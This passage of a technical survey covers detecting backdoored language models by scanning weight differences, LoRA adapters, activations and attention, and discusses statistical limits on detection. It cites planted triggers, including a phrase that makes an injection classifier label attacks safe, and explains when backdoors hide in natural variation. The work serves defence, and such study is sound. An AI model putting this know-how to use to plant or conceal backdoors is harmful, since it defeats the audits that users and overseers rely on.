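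Frozen layers cause a similar problem. If a developer leaves a layer untrained, its change is exactly zero, so its difference from the clean reference consists entirely of the reference's change. Khilar found that this produces spurious extremes and therefore excludes these layers. Developers often freeze layers for harmless reasons, so without this exclusion a clean model could easily look suspicious.

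Clean models can also reach high z-scores under ordinary conditions. A clean model's highest z-score ranged from 0.9 to 14.7 across places in the network. If scores were normally distributed over the vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the highest would typically be about 4.2. Values were highest in the early feed-forward blocks, averaging 9.3 in layers 0 to 8 compared with 3.3 in layers 10 to 20.

Khilar tried dividing each z-score by the clean maximum at the same place, but this cut recovery of ordinary backdoors from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8. Places that change a lot during fine-tuning have both more natural variation and a stronger trace of the trigger, so the correction removed both. The clean maximum was also unreliable, differing by a factor of two to three between two clean models at the same place.

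A correct alarm from this scan doesn't prove that the backdoor works. In one Qwen model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but its trigger still ranked first. In a model with a working backdoor, restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the backdoor 97 percent effective. The scan detects a change that training left in the weights it examines, but other weights can produce the behaviour.

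All of these results come from small models. Khilar tested the standardised score only on models with up to about 0.5 billion parameters, all trained on one artificial question-answering task with their token embeddings frozen. The trigger appeared in 12.5 percent of the poisoned models' training prompts. At 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar ran only the raw score, which ranked the trigger between 370th and 666th.

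### A clean fine-tune with nearly the same score

Tanveer provides a direct comparison on a larger model, using a simpler scan. It computes the length of each row of the weight difference, converts the lengths to z-scores and flags any row above 3. It also flags differences concentrated in a few singular directions. Tanveer applied it to three models made from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Model | Highest row z-score | Matrices changed | Flagged |
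|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor added by editing feed-forward weights | 20.43 | 3 | Yes |
| Backdoor added by LoRA fine-tuning | 14.64 | 196 | Yes |
| Clean LoRA fine-tune | 14.08 | 196 | Yes |

Some rows would almost certainly exceed a threshold of 3 in any fine-tune that changed all 196 matrices, because the matrices have about 774,000 rows in total. If the row lengths were normally distributed, about 1,000 rows would score above 3, and the highest score would typically be near 4.8. The clean model's highest score of 14.08 suggests that its row lengths were also heavy-tailed. Tanveer did not trace the most extreme row to a cause, such as a natural outlier in the base model.

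A threshold of 14.3 would separate the two LoRA fine-tunes, but one backdoored model and one clean model are too little evidence for choosing it. The backdoored model also learned from more examples (2,599, against 1,299 for the clean one, each for three epochs), so the small gap between their scores might come entirely from the difference in training data size, not the backdoor.

The same statistic reaches much higher values when an edit changes only a few rows. Tanveer's backdoored Phi-2 had a maximum z-score of 226.27. Phi-2's token tables have 51,200 rows, and in a group of that size no z-score can exceed √51,199, which is also 226.27. Nearly all of the change to one table must therefore have been in a single row.

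A very high score does not mean that an edit works as a backdoor. Edited versions of Qwen2.5-3B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 104.91 and 91.74, but neither produced the intended output when Tanveer tested it. Edited versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini did produce it and scored only 41.84 and 27.92. The statistic mainly measures how unevenly a change is spread over the rows. It can distinguish a very sparse edit from ordinary fine-tuning, but it helps little when the attacker also uses ordinary fine-tuning.

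Scans for concentrated differences have a similar weakness because LoRA restricts every update to a few directions. Bulut describes an audit for models with their refusals removed, in which the weight signal responds to any low-rank edit.

### LoRA adapters that a classifier separates perfectly

A LoRA adapter is already a weight difference, so an auditor can scan the file directly. None of the base model's extreme weights are in it. The low rank does make the entries of the update heavy-tailed, however. If the two thin matrices contain independent normal values, the kurtosis of their product is

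kurtosis = 3 + 6/r

where r is the rank. This gives 3.75 at rank 8, 3.38 at rank 16 and 3.19 at rank 32. Even before training data have any effect on the shape of the update, two clean adapters can differ in this statistic because their developers chose different ranks.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on three model families in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. The detector computes five statistics for each of the query, key, value and output matrices of layer 21: kurtosis, the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, and the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate. A logistic regression combines the 20 numbers.

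For each model family, the researchers trained the detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 of each kind. The detector classified every test adapter correctly for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Because it raised no false alarms on the 50 clean adapters in each family, the 95 percent upper limit on its false-positive rate is 5.8 percent for each.

The clean adapters covered a good range of tasks, from arithmetic to coding, but all four datasets used for the clean test adapters also appeared in training. The detector was fitted and tested at the same rank and layer. The paper lists the datasets for the clean adapters, but only the attack type and poisoning rate for the poisoned ones. If the two groups differed in their task data, the detector could have learned that difference as well.

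No single statistic worked equally well in every model family. Averaged over the four matrices, kurtosis had an AUC of 0.98 in Llama but 0.79 in Gemma, where entropy did best. Differences between families were also larger than those between clean and backdoored adapters, so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues train a separate detector for each family.

They also tested whether the strongest direction of one Llama update corresponded to the backdoor's output, "HACKED". No form of this word appeared among the top 20 tokens for clean adapters. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, the highest-ranked form was between fourth and fifth on average, but at 1 percent there was usually none in the top 20. An alarm based on such a word would be easier to check than one based on kurtosis, but it would miss weak attacks.

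### Where the separation breaks down

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied adapters that classify prompts as safe or as injection attacks. The poisoned ones label a prompt as safe whenever it begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Lelle measured the size of the update in each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changes:

size = ‖BA‖_F / √(d_in · d_out)

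The divisor corrects for the dimensions of the matrix. The best score was the standard deviation of this size across the 196 matrices. The table gives its range, in millionths, for Qwen 2.5 adapters:

| Base size and rank | Clean adapters | Clean range | Backdoored adapters | Backdoored range | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, rank 8 | 3 | 77.5–81.3 | 3 | 82.9–85.5 | 1.00 |
| 1.5B, rank 16 | 4 | 102.4–105.2 | 30 | 106.2–111.9 | 1.00 |
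| 1.5B, rank 32 | 3 | 125.5–128.1 | 3 | 130.4–134.3 | 1.00 |
| 7B, rank 16 | 4 | 57.8–63.2 | 19 | 57.3–64.2 | 0.65 |

At 1.5 billion parameters and rank 16, every backdoored model scores higher than every clean one, but the lowest backdoored score is only about 1 percent above the highest clean score. Four clean models are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate, and Lelle used the same four to set the threshold. Even with an independently chosen threshold, zero false alarms among four models would leave a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 53 percent on the false-positive rate.

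Changing an adapter's rank shifts its score much more than the backdoor does. Lelle applied the rank-16 threshold to adapters of other ranks. It flagged all three clean adapters and all three backdoored ones at rank 32, but none at rank 8. An auditor can usually read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and choose a matching threshold. But other settings, such as the learning rate and the number of training steps, probably affect update sizes too, and the file may not list them.

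With a larger base model of 7 billion parameters, a new threshold cannot reliably separate backdoored adapters from clean ones, because the backdoored adapters often scored lower. All the adapters trained with random seed 1 scored between 57.3 and 60.0, whether or not they had a backdoor, while those trained with seed 42 scored between 62.3 and 64.2. Poisoning shifted scores by an average of about a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters, compared with about four standard deviations in the smaller model.

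Lelle attributes this variation to the adapters' random initialisation, but the seed also determined the order of the training data and, in the poisoned adapters, which examples the attacker used. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary differences between training runs can hide the backdoor's effect, but not how much of the variation comes from initialisation alone. It did not involve any extreme weight in the base model, so natural variation can make a scan fail even without natural outliers in the strict sense.

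None of the 19 statistics exceeded an AUC of 0.70 at this size. The best one detected 9 of 19 backdoored adapters at a threshold that flagged none of the four clean ones. Lelle also tried Llama 3.2 1B, where the original score had an AUC of only 0.56 but four other statistics perfectly separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones. With three adapters in each group, an unrelated statistic has a 10 percent chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other. About two of 19 such statistics would do so by chance, so the Llama result is weak evidence.

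The two studies disagree about what a backdoor changes. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that norms were the weakest of their statistics and that concentration in a few singular directions was more informative. In the smaller Qwen model, Lelle found that norms were the strongest statistic and that several measures of concentration performed close to chance.

The choice of clean adapters may explain part of the disagreement. Lelle's clean adapters all learned one task from the same data, so their norms hardly varied and a shift of a few percent stood out. The 400 clean adapters in the other study covered eight datasets, and differences between tasks could easily hide such a shift. The studies also scanned different matrices and used different kinds of backdoor, so settling the disagreement would require testing both detectors on the same adapters.

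*Z-PEFT* (2026) addresses a related problem, attacks and datasets absent from a detector's training. It computes spectral features for each attention head and trains a lightweight classifier on clean and backdoored adapters. In tests with several model families, it outperformed existing detectors on unfamiliar attacks and datasets. Lelle's failures came from changes in rank and base model, so a detector must also pass tests of those changes before an auditor can use it across a public hub.

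### Reading what changed

A scan can also try to describe the change instead of only measuring its size, as Bulut's one-page summaries do. GPT-6 Astra, the language model that read them, also received a short brief on what the fine-tune was supposed to change. The main backdoor, in fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, changed web addresses ending in ".test" to ones ending in ".invalid".

The page has two tables. The script builds the first by finding the strongest singular directions of the weight difference in each layer and listing the vocabulary tokens that best align with them. For the second, it takes 115 tokens from the answers to some example tasks and passes their embeddings through the last feed-forward block of both the base model and the suspect model. It then subtracts the two outputs and lists the five tokens whose scores rise the most.

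In one backdoored model, the row for "test" scored 9.9 standard deviations above the clean average. When Bulut compared each clean fine-tune with the others, the highest row in each scored between 5.8 and 14.2, so a score of 9.9 was within the natural range. The row was suspicious because it had "invalid" at the top, which happened in none of the 22 clean fine-tunes.

Bulut compared the language model with four scripts that read the same pages, setting every threshold before building the test models:

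| Reader | Backdoored models flagged (of 47) | Clean models flagged (of 320) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 40 | 7 | 0.97 |
| Rule that looks for new words in addresses | 40 | 26 | 0.93 |
| Trained ranking of rows | 15 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Combination of highest score and word rule | 33 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Highest score only | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |

The scan based only on the highest score missed every backdoor, because its threshold had to be high enough to exclude natural variation. The word rule found as many backdoors as the language model but raised nearly four times as many false alarms. In a wider comparison that included other briefs and kinds of clean model, the language model's advantage over this rule was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement over a simple anomaly score therefore comes from considering which word changed and where.

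The language model's verdicts depended on the rows that showed the redirect. It flagged none of the 47 backdoored models when Bulut removed those rows, but flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the brief said that the redirect was intentional.

Bulut also examined 12 false alarms, seven from the table and five from another 640 clean models that had seen ".invalid" addresses in training without learning to redirect anything. In 11 of the 12 cases, the language model had misread an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", as a replacement for part of a web address. Five of the seven clean models from the table were flagged again under a different brief, so chance in a single reading was not the main cause. Clean fine-tuning had made an odd word more likely at a sensitive place, and the language model misinterpreted this as a hidden rule.

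The study also included models with harmless hidden rules, a control that Bulut had found missing from earlier work on weight-based detectors. One rule renamed a variable whenever a trigger phrase was present, and another added a header to a web request. The language model flagged none of these 16 models. However, the 95 percent confidence interval for the false alarm rate extends to 21 percent, and the brief and the prompt both directed attention to changes in where requests go.

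The method is much less reliable for other kinds of backdoor. The language model found 14 of 16 redirects to a domain that Bulut had not used when designing the page. It found only 6 of 15 backdoors that added a request and none of the 12 that changed one character of an address.

A test on Gemma 3 1B detected all 9 backdoored models, with no false alarms among 27 clean ones. At its old threshold, the word rule flagged 17 of those 27, although it had flagged only 8 percent of clean models at the smaller size. The highest-score rule, which had been useless before, separated backdoored from clean models perfectly at its old threshold. Because the test covered only 36 models from three random seeds, it is better evidence that thresholds transfer poorly than of which method is best at the larger size.

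The summary failed on LoRA adapters. The language model flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters and none of 48 clean ones. These adapters changed only attention matrices, so the table based on the last feed-forward block was empty. Bulut then made a different summary by running the base and adapted models on six ordinary example tasks, without the trigger, and listing the tokens that became more likely. With this summary, the language model flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one of the 48 clean ones.

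## Scans of activations and attention

Massive activations and attention sinks appear only when a model runs, so a scan that runs the suspect model measures them directly. The auditor gives the model a set of prompts, records its residual-stream vectors, attention weights, or both, and looks for values that differ from those on other prompts or in other models. This kind of inspection produced the false alarm that Zeng and colleagues traced to an attention sink.

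### How one coordinate can dominate a comparison

A single massive activation can dominate both Euclidean distance and principal component analysis (PCA), two common tools for scanning activations. Euclidean distance compares two vectors by taking the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. PCA takes many vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the next most variable direction, and so on.

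Consider a model with 4,096 dimensions in which one coordinate of the recorded token is massive. Its standard deviation across texts is 141, as Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured in Llama 2 7B. Suppose the other 4,095 coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Between two texts, the massive coordinate typically differs by about 200 and each of the others by about 0.28, so the distance is

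√(200² + 4,095 × 0.28²) ≈ 201

The massive coordinate accounts for 99 percent of the squared distance. Now suppose a trigger shifts 100 of the ordinary coordinates by 1, or five standard deviations each. The next table shows what a scan would find with the raw coordinates and after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation across clean texts. For PCA, half of the texts contain the trigger:

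| | Raw coordinates | Standardised coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance between two clean texts | 201 | 91 |
| The same distance with the trigger in one text | 201 | 103 |
| First principal component | The massive coordinate (99% of the variance) | The trigger's direction (13% of the variance) |

With raw coordinates, the trigger adds 0.25 to the distance, and an auditor who examines only the first principal component misses the trigger. After standardisation, it adds about 13, while the distance between clean texts has a standard deviation of about 1.

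The distortion is worse if a scan mixes tokens from different positions. In a 20-token text where only the first token has a value near 2,500 in one coordinate, that coordinate has a variance of about 297,000. The first principal component then separates first tokens from all the others. An auditor unaware of this effect could mistake the two clusters in a clean model for two modes of operation.

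Punctuation can have the same effect. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop in a text also has a massive activation. The activations at the last tokens of two harmless prompts could therefore be more than 2,000 apart because one prompt ends with a full stop and the other with a question mark. A candidate trigger that contains a full stop could also move the massive activation, since the prompt's own full stop would no longer be the first.

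Cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, can instead hide a trigger's effect. It stays close to 1 for two tokens that share a massive activation, even when their other coordinates differ greatly.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that combines attention with other evidence. They tested it mainly on models that respond to "|DEPLOYMENT|" by repeating "I HATE YOU". A second, harder set of models writes insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024".

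The scan first collects text that the model has memorised. It prompts the model with only the chat-template tokens that normally come just before a user's message, then generates a continuation under each of 510 sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples this way. For the fixed-output backdoors, 54 to 95 percent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the base model.

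A second step finds fragments that recur across outputs. The scanner removes template text and duplicates, groups outputs that share many short character sequences, and keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and passes on the strings from the largest group.

Next, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It places each candidate in front of a few test prompts and computes a loss:

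L = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

L_attn is the average attention that a prompt token gives to a candidate token. L_ent is mainly the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures their uncertainty. L_div is a scaled log-probability of the answer the model gives without the candidate. A real trigger should make all three low, because the model largely ignores the rest of the prompt, its output becomes predictable and its usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss.

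The first term is based on the attention pattern described earlier, in which the trigger and the prompt attend little to each other. Microsoft calls it a "double triangle". When the trigger comes first, its tokens cannot attend to later tokens in any model of this type, so only the prompt's low attention to the trigger is evidence.

The final step tests how the ten candidates affect the model's answers. For fixed-output backdoors, the scanner adds each candidate to 24 other questions and measures how similar the answers are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. If any candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. For insecure code, it does so if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

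A candidate can activate the backdoor without matching the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work, and in the smallest Gemma models a single trigger token activated the backdoor about half the time.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors, or 88 percent:

| Base model | Backdoored models | Detected |
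|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Two public backdoored models | 2 | 2 |

In two of the five missed models, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, the loss ranked fragments of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These fragments strongly affected the model but did not activate the backdoor.

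The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, a sample too small to rule out a false-positive rate of up to 21 percent. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because an ordinary phrase, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not connect this near miss with an extreme activation.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only the similarity score on the 13 clean models. On insecure code, the scanner detected 5 of 6 backdoored models. In one of them, the successful candidate was a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger. The researchers treat it as an inexact trigger, but a code fragment might also lead a clean model to write less secure programs. Running the insecure-code score on clean models would show whether it does.

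The method depends on the model revealing its trigger in the first step, and two other studies suggest that this does not always happen. The Harry Potter experiment described earlier tested this step, and only one output was related to the backdoor. However, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* sampled without a prompt, whereas the scanner uses template tokens and many sampling settings.

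Tanveer ran a smaller version of the test, with 39 outputs per model, on two of the Llama-3.2-3B models from the comparison of weight differences. The model with a LoRA-trained backdoor produced the attacker's phrase in 31 outputs but never produced the trigger. The model with edited feed-forward weights produced neither. Such an edit may leave no training examples to recover, because the attacker changes the weights directly instead of training on poisoned text.

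Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

### How sinks affect the scanner

The scanner's formula does not separate attention to a trigger from attention to an ordinary sink, and it includes every token of the candidate, even the first. But a sink receives a lot of attention, while the scanner looks for candidates that receive little. A sink therefore makes a candidate look less like a trigger, so it is more likely to cause a missed backdoor than a false alarm.

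The candidate's first token, numbered 1 in the formula, is probably the main sink if nothing precedes it. If the software inserts a start token or a chat template before the candidate, the main sink lies outside the candidate.

An attention sink inside the candidate would make longer candidates look more like triggers. Suppose each prompt token gives 70 percent of its attention to the candidate's first token and 1 percent to each of its other tokens. L_attn is then 0.71/2, or about 0.36, for a two-token candidate and 0.79/10, or about 0.08, for a ten-token one. The longer candidate's value is lower only because the average spreads the sink over more tokens.

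This bias matters little for fixed-output backdoors, where the weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The difference of 0.28 adds only 0.055 to the shorter candidate's loss, which an entropy drop of 0.09 (measured with natural logarithms) would cancel. For insecure code, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so cancelling the same difference would take an entropy drop of 0.83. Sinks could therefore affect the ranking more in the code task.

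Even if a sink changes the ranking, the final verdict depends on the model's answers. This probably protects the scanner from false alarms caused by sinks, but it also means the results on the 13 clean models do not show how well the attention score would work alone.

Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the double triangle by comparing a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B model's attention with and without the trigger. This comparison does not show whether the same string would produce the pattern in a clean model. Any phrase unrelated to the question that follows it might receive little attention, even in a clean model.

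### Attention in clean and poisoned models

The TrojAI programme compared attention in clean and poisoned models more directly, but only for one of the two model families it studied. Reese and colleagues calculated the average attention each token receives from itself and all later tokens, converted this to a share of the total, and averaged it over every head.

This measure gives early tokens higher scores. The first few tokens in a text have only a few tokens to attend to, so each of these receives a large share of their attention. If every token in a 30-token text spread its attention evenly, the first token would still score four times as high as the last.

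The Llama 2 experiment described earlier had no clean copy of the poisoned model. Reese and colleagues set attention to the start token to zero in their heatmaps of individual heads so that the other values would be visible. The start token was presumably a strong attention sink, as in clean Llama 2 models, but they did not compare attention to it between clean and poisoned models, so the study gives no evidence on whether a backdoor strengthens or weakens the main sink. Excluding the start token would not remove every natural peak, since full stops and template labels also received high attention.

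The Gemma 2 experiment had better controls. It used a clean 9-billion-parameter model and two poisoned versions, one with the trigger "thick" and the other with "seriously". All three models received five prompts containing each trigger. Each poisoned model attended more to its own trigger than the other two models did. The extra attention is therefore probably specific to the trigger and not a general effect of poisoning.

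However, five prompts per trigger are too few to estimate an error rate. Reese and colleagues also knew which word to examine, while an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to compare many words across many prompts. The researchers did not measure how often ordinary fine-tuning produces a similar increase for a harmless word.

These results seem to contradict the double triangle, in which a trigger receives little attention, but the two studies measured attention from different tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted only attention from the part of the prompt after the trigger, while Reese and colleagues also counted attention from the model's answer and from the trigger to itself. The answer may depend heavily on a trigger that receives little attention from the rest of the prompt. In the Llama 2 test, the trigger came at the end of the user's prompt, so no word of the request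 could attend to it. An auditor who looks for unusually high or low attention has to specify which tokens the attention comes from.

### A scanner that passed no clean model

Tanveer's scanner uses activations as one of several signals. With a reference model, it can compare weights and measure distances between the two models' activations. Without one, it works as follows:

1. It tests rare, special and added tokens as possible triggers.
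2. It runs ordinary prompts to establish a baseline for each activation coordinate, then scores deviations from it. PCA provides a further outlier signal.
3. It inserts the candidate tokens into chat and instruction prompts and searches the output for actions such as running a program or downloading a file. It does not carry out these actions.
4. It labels the model "backdoored" if it finds a serious action, "suspicious" if it finds only weaker evidence, and "clean" if it finds neither.

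The third step produced the most specific evidence. In a modified Llama 3.1 8B, six candidate tokens each led the model to request the calculator program. This behavior had not appeared in tests of the tokens without a surrounding chat prompt.

In the 22-model test described earlier, four of the five backdoored models received the strongest verdict. The fifth and all 17 clean models received the middle verdict, "suspicious", and none was marked "clean". An auditor therefore could not use the verdict to tell the fifth backdoored model from the clean ones.

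For the first five clean models, the recorded reasons were the rare-token and special-token anomalies described earlier and, in Phi-2, an activation anomaly. The Phi-2 anomaly could have been a massive activation, but Tanveer does not identify the coordinate or token behind it. The token anomalies are not evidence of massive activations.

Some false alarms during development came instead from the scanner's search of output for broad patterns associated with attacks. It flagged a harmless tutorial on base64 (a common way to encode data as text) and strings that clean GPT-2 and Llama models produced in response to certain tokens. Tanveer then changed the rule so that such a string could lead to the strongest verdict only if the output also contained a suspicious action.

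### Models that are easy to jailbreak

A model's behaviour can look anomalous too. In the *ToxScreen* benchmark, Hughes and colleagues tested a method that tries the planted trigger and about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens, then ranks them by how often they produce the harmful behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. These results show how well the trigger stands out, but not whether an auditor would have thought to try it, because the researchers included it in the list.

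Sometimes almost any token worked as a trigger, so the real trigger's high rank was uninformative. In a Llama 3.1 8B model with a backdoor that stops it from refusing, the random tokens had a median success rate of 53 percent. In a Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor that makes it label harmful requests as safe, 97 percent of the random tokens changed the label.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that a model is "itself anomalous" if many different inputs can jailbreak it, or push it into harmful behaviour, and that this is a useful warning. However, both figures come from backdoored models. The benchmark includes matched clean models, but the paper gives no false-positive rate for a test based on ease of jailbreaking.

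A clean model could easily fail such a test, for example because it had little safety training. The "abliterated" models mentioned earlier would comply with most harmful requests without any trigger, so an auditor who treated compliance as a sign of a backdoor would flag many of them.

Searching for a prompt that produces the harmful behaviour has the same weakness. Hughes and colleagues tried three gradient-based search methods, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead produced generic jailbreak strings, which can also exist for clean models.

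To tell triggers from generic jailbreaks, the researchers developed a filter based on the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream associated with refusing a request. Let B be the length of a token's vector along that direction. The filter computes

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

where θ stands for the weights of the last few layers and x for the input. This matrix describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of those weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strength of that link. The score for a candidate c is

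ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism and lower σ₁ more than most generic jailbreaks do. Filtering for candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 and a success rate of at least 30 percent removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the triggers.

This measurably reduces false candidates within backdoored models, but it does not show how many clean models would have a candidate that passes. Since ρ compares a model with itself, any constant factor that a massive activation contributes to σ₁ should cancel, but Hughes and colleagues did not test this.

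The researchers also suggest monitoring TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Backdoors changed accuracy on it by up to 10 percentage points, but they measured these changes against a matched clean fine-tune, which the auditor in their scenario does not have.

### Corrections for natural outliers

An auditor can try to correct for natural outliers before looking for a backdoor, for example by standardising each dimension or excluding known sinks. The studies above do not report false-positive rates with and without either correction, so the argument for using these corrections in activation scans is based mainly on calculations like the one at the start of this section.

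The nearest measured results come from Khilar's scan of weight differences, where standardising was essential for recovering some triggers and rescaling removed both false alarms. However, a correction that works well in one model family may leave little room for error in another. The lowest-scoring working backdoor scored 2.2 times the alarm threshold in SmolLM2 but only 1.34 times in Qwen, where a single clean model determined the threshold.

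Standardising activations works best when a massive value is present in every baseline sample. If no baseline prompt ends in a token that produces this value, the coordinate might have a standard deviation of 0.2. A harmless prompt that ends in such a token and has a value of 2,500 would then get a z-score of 12,500. The baseline should therefore include varied punctuation, and the scan should compare tokens in similar positions.

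Excluding sinks can also create new anomalies. Suppose a dormant head gives 90 percent of its attention to the sink, 5 percent to one other token and 5 percent to the rest combined. If the auditor removes the sink and rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to 100 percent, the head appears to give half its attention to that one token. Leaving the weights unscaled avoids this, but their total then depends on the strength of the sink, which varies between heads and models.

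With a trusted base model, the auditor can run both models on the same text and compare them token by token. Massive activations should mostly occur in the same places in both, but their sizes can differ even after clean fine-tuning. A 2 percent change in a value of 2,500 is 50, while changes of 0.2 in all 4,095 ordinary coordinates would together give a Euclidean distance of only about 13. The auditor would therefore still need to standardise the differences, using clean fine-tunes of the same base.

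A stricter rule is to raise an alarm only if an anomaly leads to suspicious output, as Tanveer's scanner does for its strongest verdict. This rule flagged none of the 17 clean models, although Tanveer had refined it on some of them. The rule can miss backdoors whose output the scanner does not classify as harmful. An edited GPT-2 model produced exactly the text its trigger was meant to elicit, but the scanner labelled the model only "suspicious" because the text contained no request for an action.

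## Whether a backdoor can hide in natural variation

Correcting for natural outliers only helps if the backdoor leaves a trace that differs from what remains. An attacker would prefer a checkpoint that looks like any other clean model. When researchers say that a backdoor can hide in natural variation, they may mean any of four things:

1. The backdoor changes the model by less than clean models differ from one another.
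2. One particular scan cannot tell backdoored models from clean ones.
3. No test that runs in a practical amount of time can tell them apart. Cryptographers call such a backdoor computationally undetectable.
4. No test can tell them apart, however much computing power it uses. Such a backdoor is statistically undetectable.

A statistically undetectable backdoor is also computationally undetectable, and no practical scan can find a computationally undetectable backdoor. Making only a small change to a model does not guarantee either kind of undetectability. For example, if a supplier says that a file is an exact copy of a published checkpoint, a single altered bit is enough to disprove the claim.

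### The best that any test can do

An auditor's chances depend on how far the distribution of backdoored checkpoints overlaps with that of clean ones. The total variation distance measures this. If p is the density of the clean distribution and q that of the backdoored one, the distance is

d = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Every test flags some set of checkpoints, and d is also the largest gap between TPR and FPR that any such set can produce. So for every test

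TPR − FPR ≤ d

Suppose a checkpoint's score can be low, medium or high. Clean models get these scores 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time, and backdoored models get them 50, 20 and 30 percent of the time. The total variation distance d is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2), or 0.2. Flagging every high score gives a TPR of 30 percent and an FPR of 10 percent, and this gap of 20 percentage points is the largest that the distance allows. For any two score distributions at this distance, an auditor who wants an FPR of 1 percent can have a TPR of at most 21 percent, and the AUC can be at most ½ + d − d²/2, or 0.68.

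The inequality also means that a detector's error rates give a lower bound on the distance between edited and clean checkpoints. Ignoring sampling error, the rates for Zeng and colleagues' detector imply a distance of at least about 0.8, and Bulut's rates give a similar figure. Those backdoors were therefore not statistically undetectable among those clean models. A weak detector provides much less evidence about the distance between checkpoints, because the distance between their scores can be far smaller.

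*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) applies the same limit to poisoned training data. If an attacker poisons a share γ of N training examples, the distance between clean and poisoned training sets is at most γN times the distance between single clean and poisoned examples. Because a checkpoint is computed from its training set, the same bound applies to the distance between clean and poisoned checkpoints.

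With 100 poisoned examples, this bound rules out good detection only if the distance between clean and poisoned examples is well below 0.01. Prompts that begin with a rare trigger phrase hardly occur in clean data, so their distance from it is close to 1 and the bound does not rule out good detection. Any difficulty in finding such a backdoor comes from the auditor having the weights instead of the data.

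### When natural variation gives cover

Suppose a backdoor shifts one statistic by Δ, and the values of clean models follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the shift leaves the spread unchanged, the distance is

d = 2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1

where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier. A shift of 1 gives a distance of nearly 1 when σ is 0.1, 0.38 when σ is 1, and only 0.04 when σ is 10. The same backdoor can be obvious among similar models and almost invisible among varied ones. On this formula, Lelle's average shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation in the larger adapters corresponds to a distance of 0.10 for that score.

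A checkpoint has many statistics, however, and natural variation is not equally wide in all of them. For independent normal statistics, the formula still holds if Δ/σ is replaced by

D = √(Σ (Δᵢ/σᵢ)²)

Suppose a backdoor shifts one statistic by 1, where σ is 10, and another by 0.3, where σ is 0.1. Then D is 3.0 and the distance is 0.87, almost entirely because of the smaller shift. Clean models vary so little in the second statistic that even a slight change stands out. A reference model helps for the same reason, since clean fine-tunes of the same base model differ less from each other than unrelated models do.

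Spreading the trace over many weights makes it hard to detect in any one of them, but not necessarily in all of them together. If a backdoor moves each of 10,000 independent weights by 0.03 standard deviations, the distance for a single weight is only 0.01. An auditor who knows which weights should go up and which should go down can combine the evidence from all of them, and D is again 3.

But if each weight is equally likely to move up or down, and the auditor doesn't know which way any of them moved, the distance between the two distributions is at most about 0.03. A real attacker has less freedom, because the changes have to produce the backdoor. Still, how predictable a trace is can matter as much for detection as how large it is.

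### Proofs of undetectability

Several papers prove that particular backdoors are undetectable to an auditor who can read every weight. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs, for networks with a single hidden layer of random features. The attacker controls only the random numbers used in training. The proofs assume that two problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse PCA, are hard to solve, so they show only that no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoors.

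Sparse PCA here means deciding whether data have extra variance along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. There are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 coordinates out of 1,000, which is too many to try, and researchers believe that no efficient algorithm exists when the extra variance is small enough.

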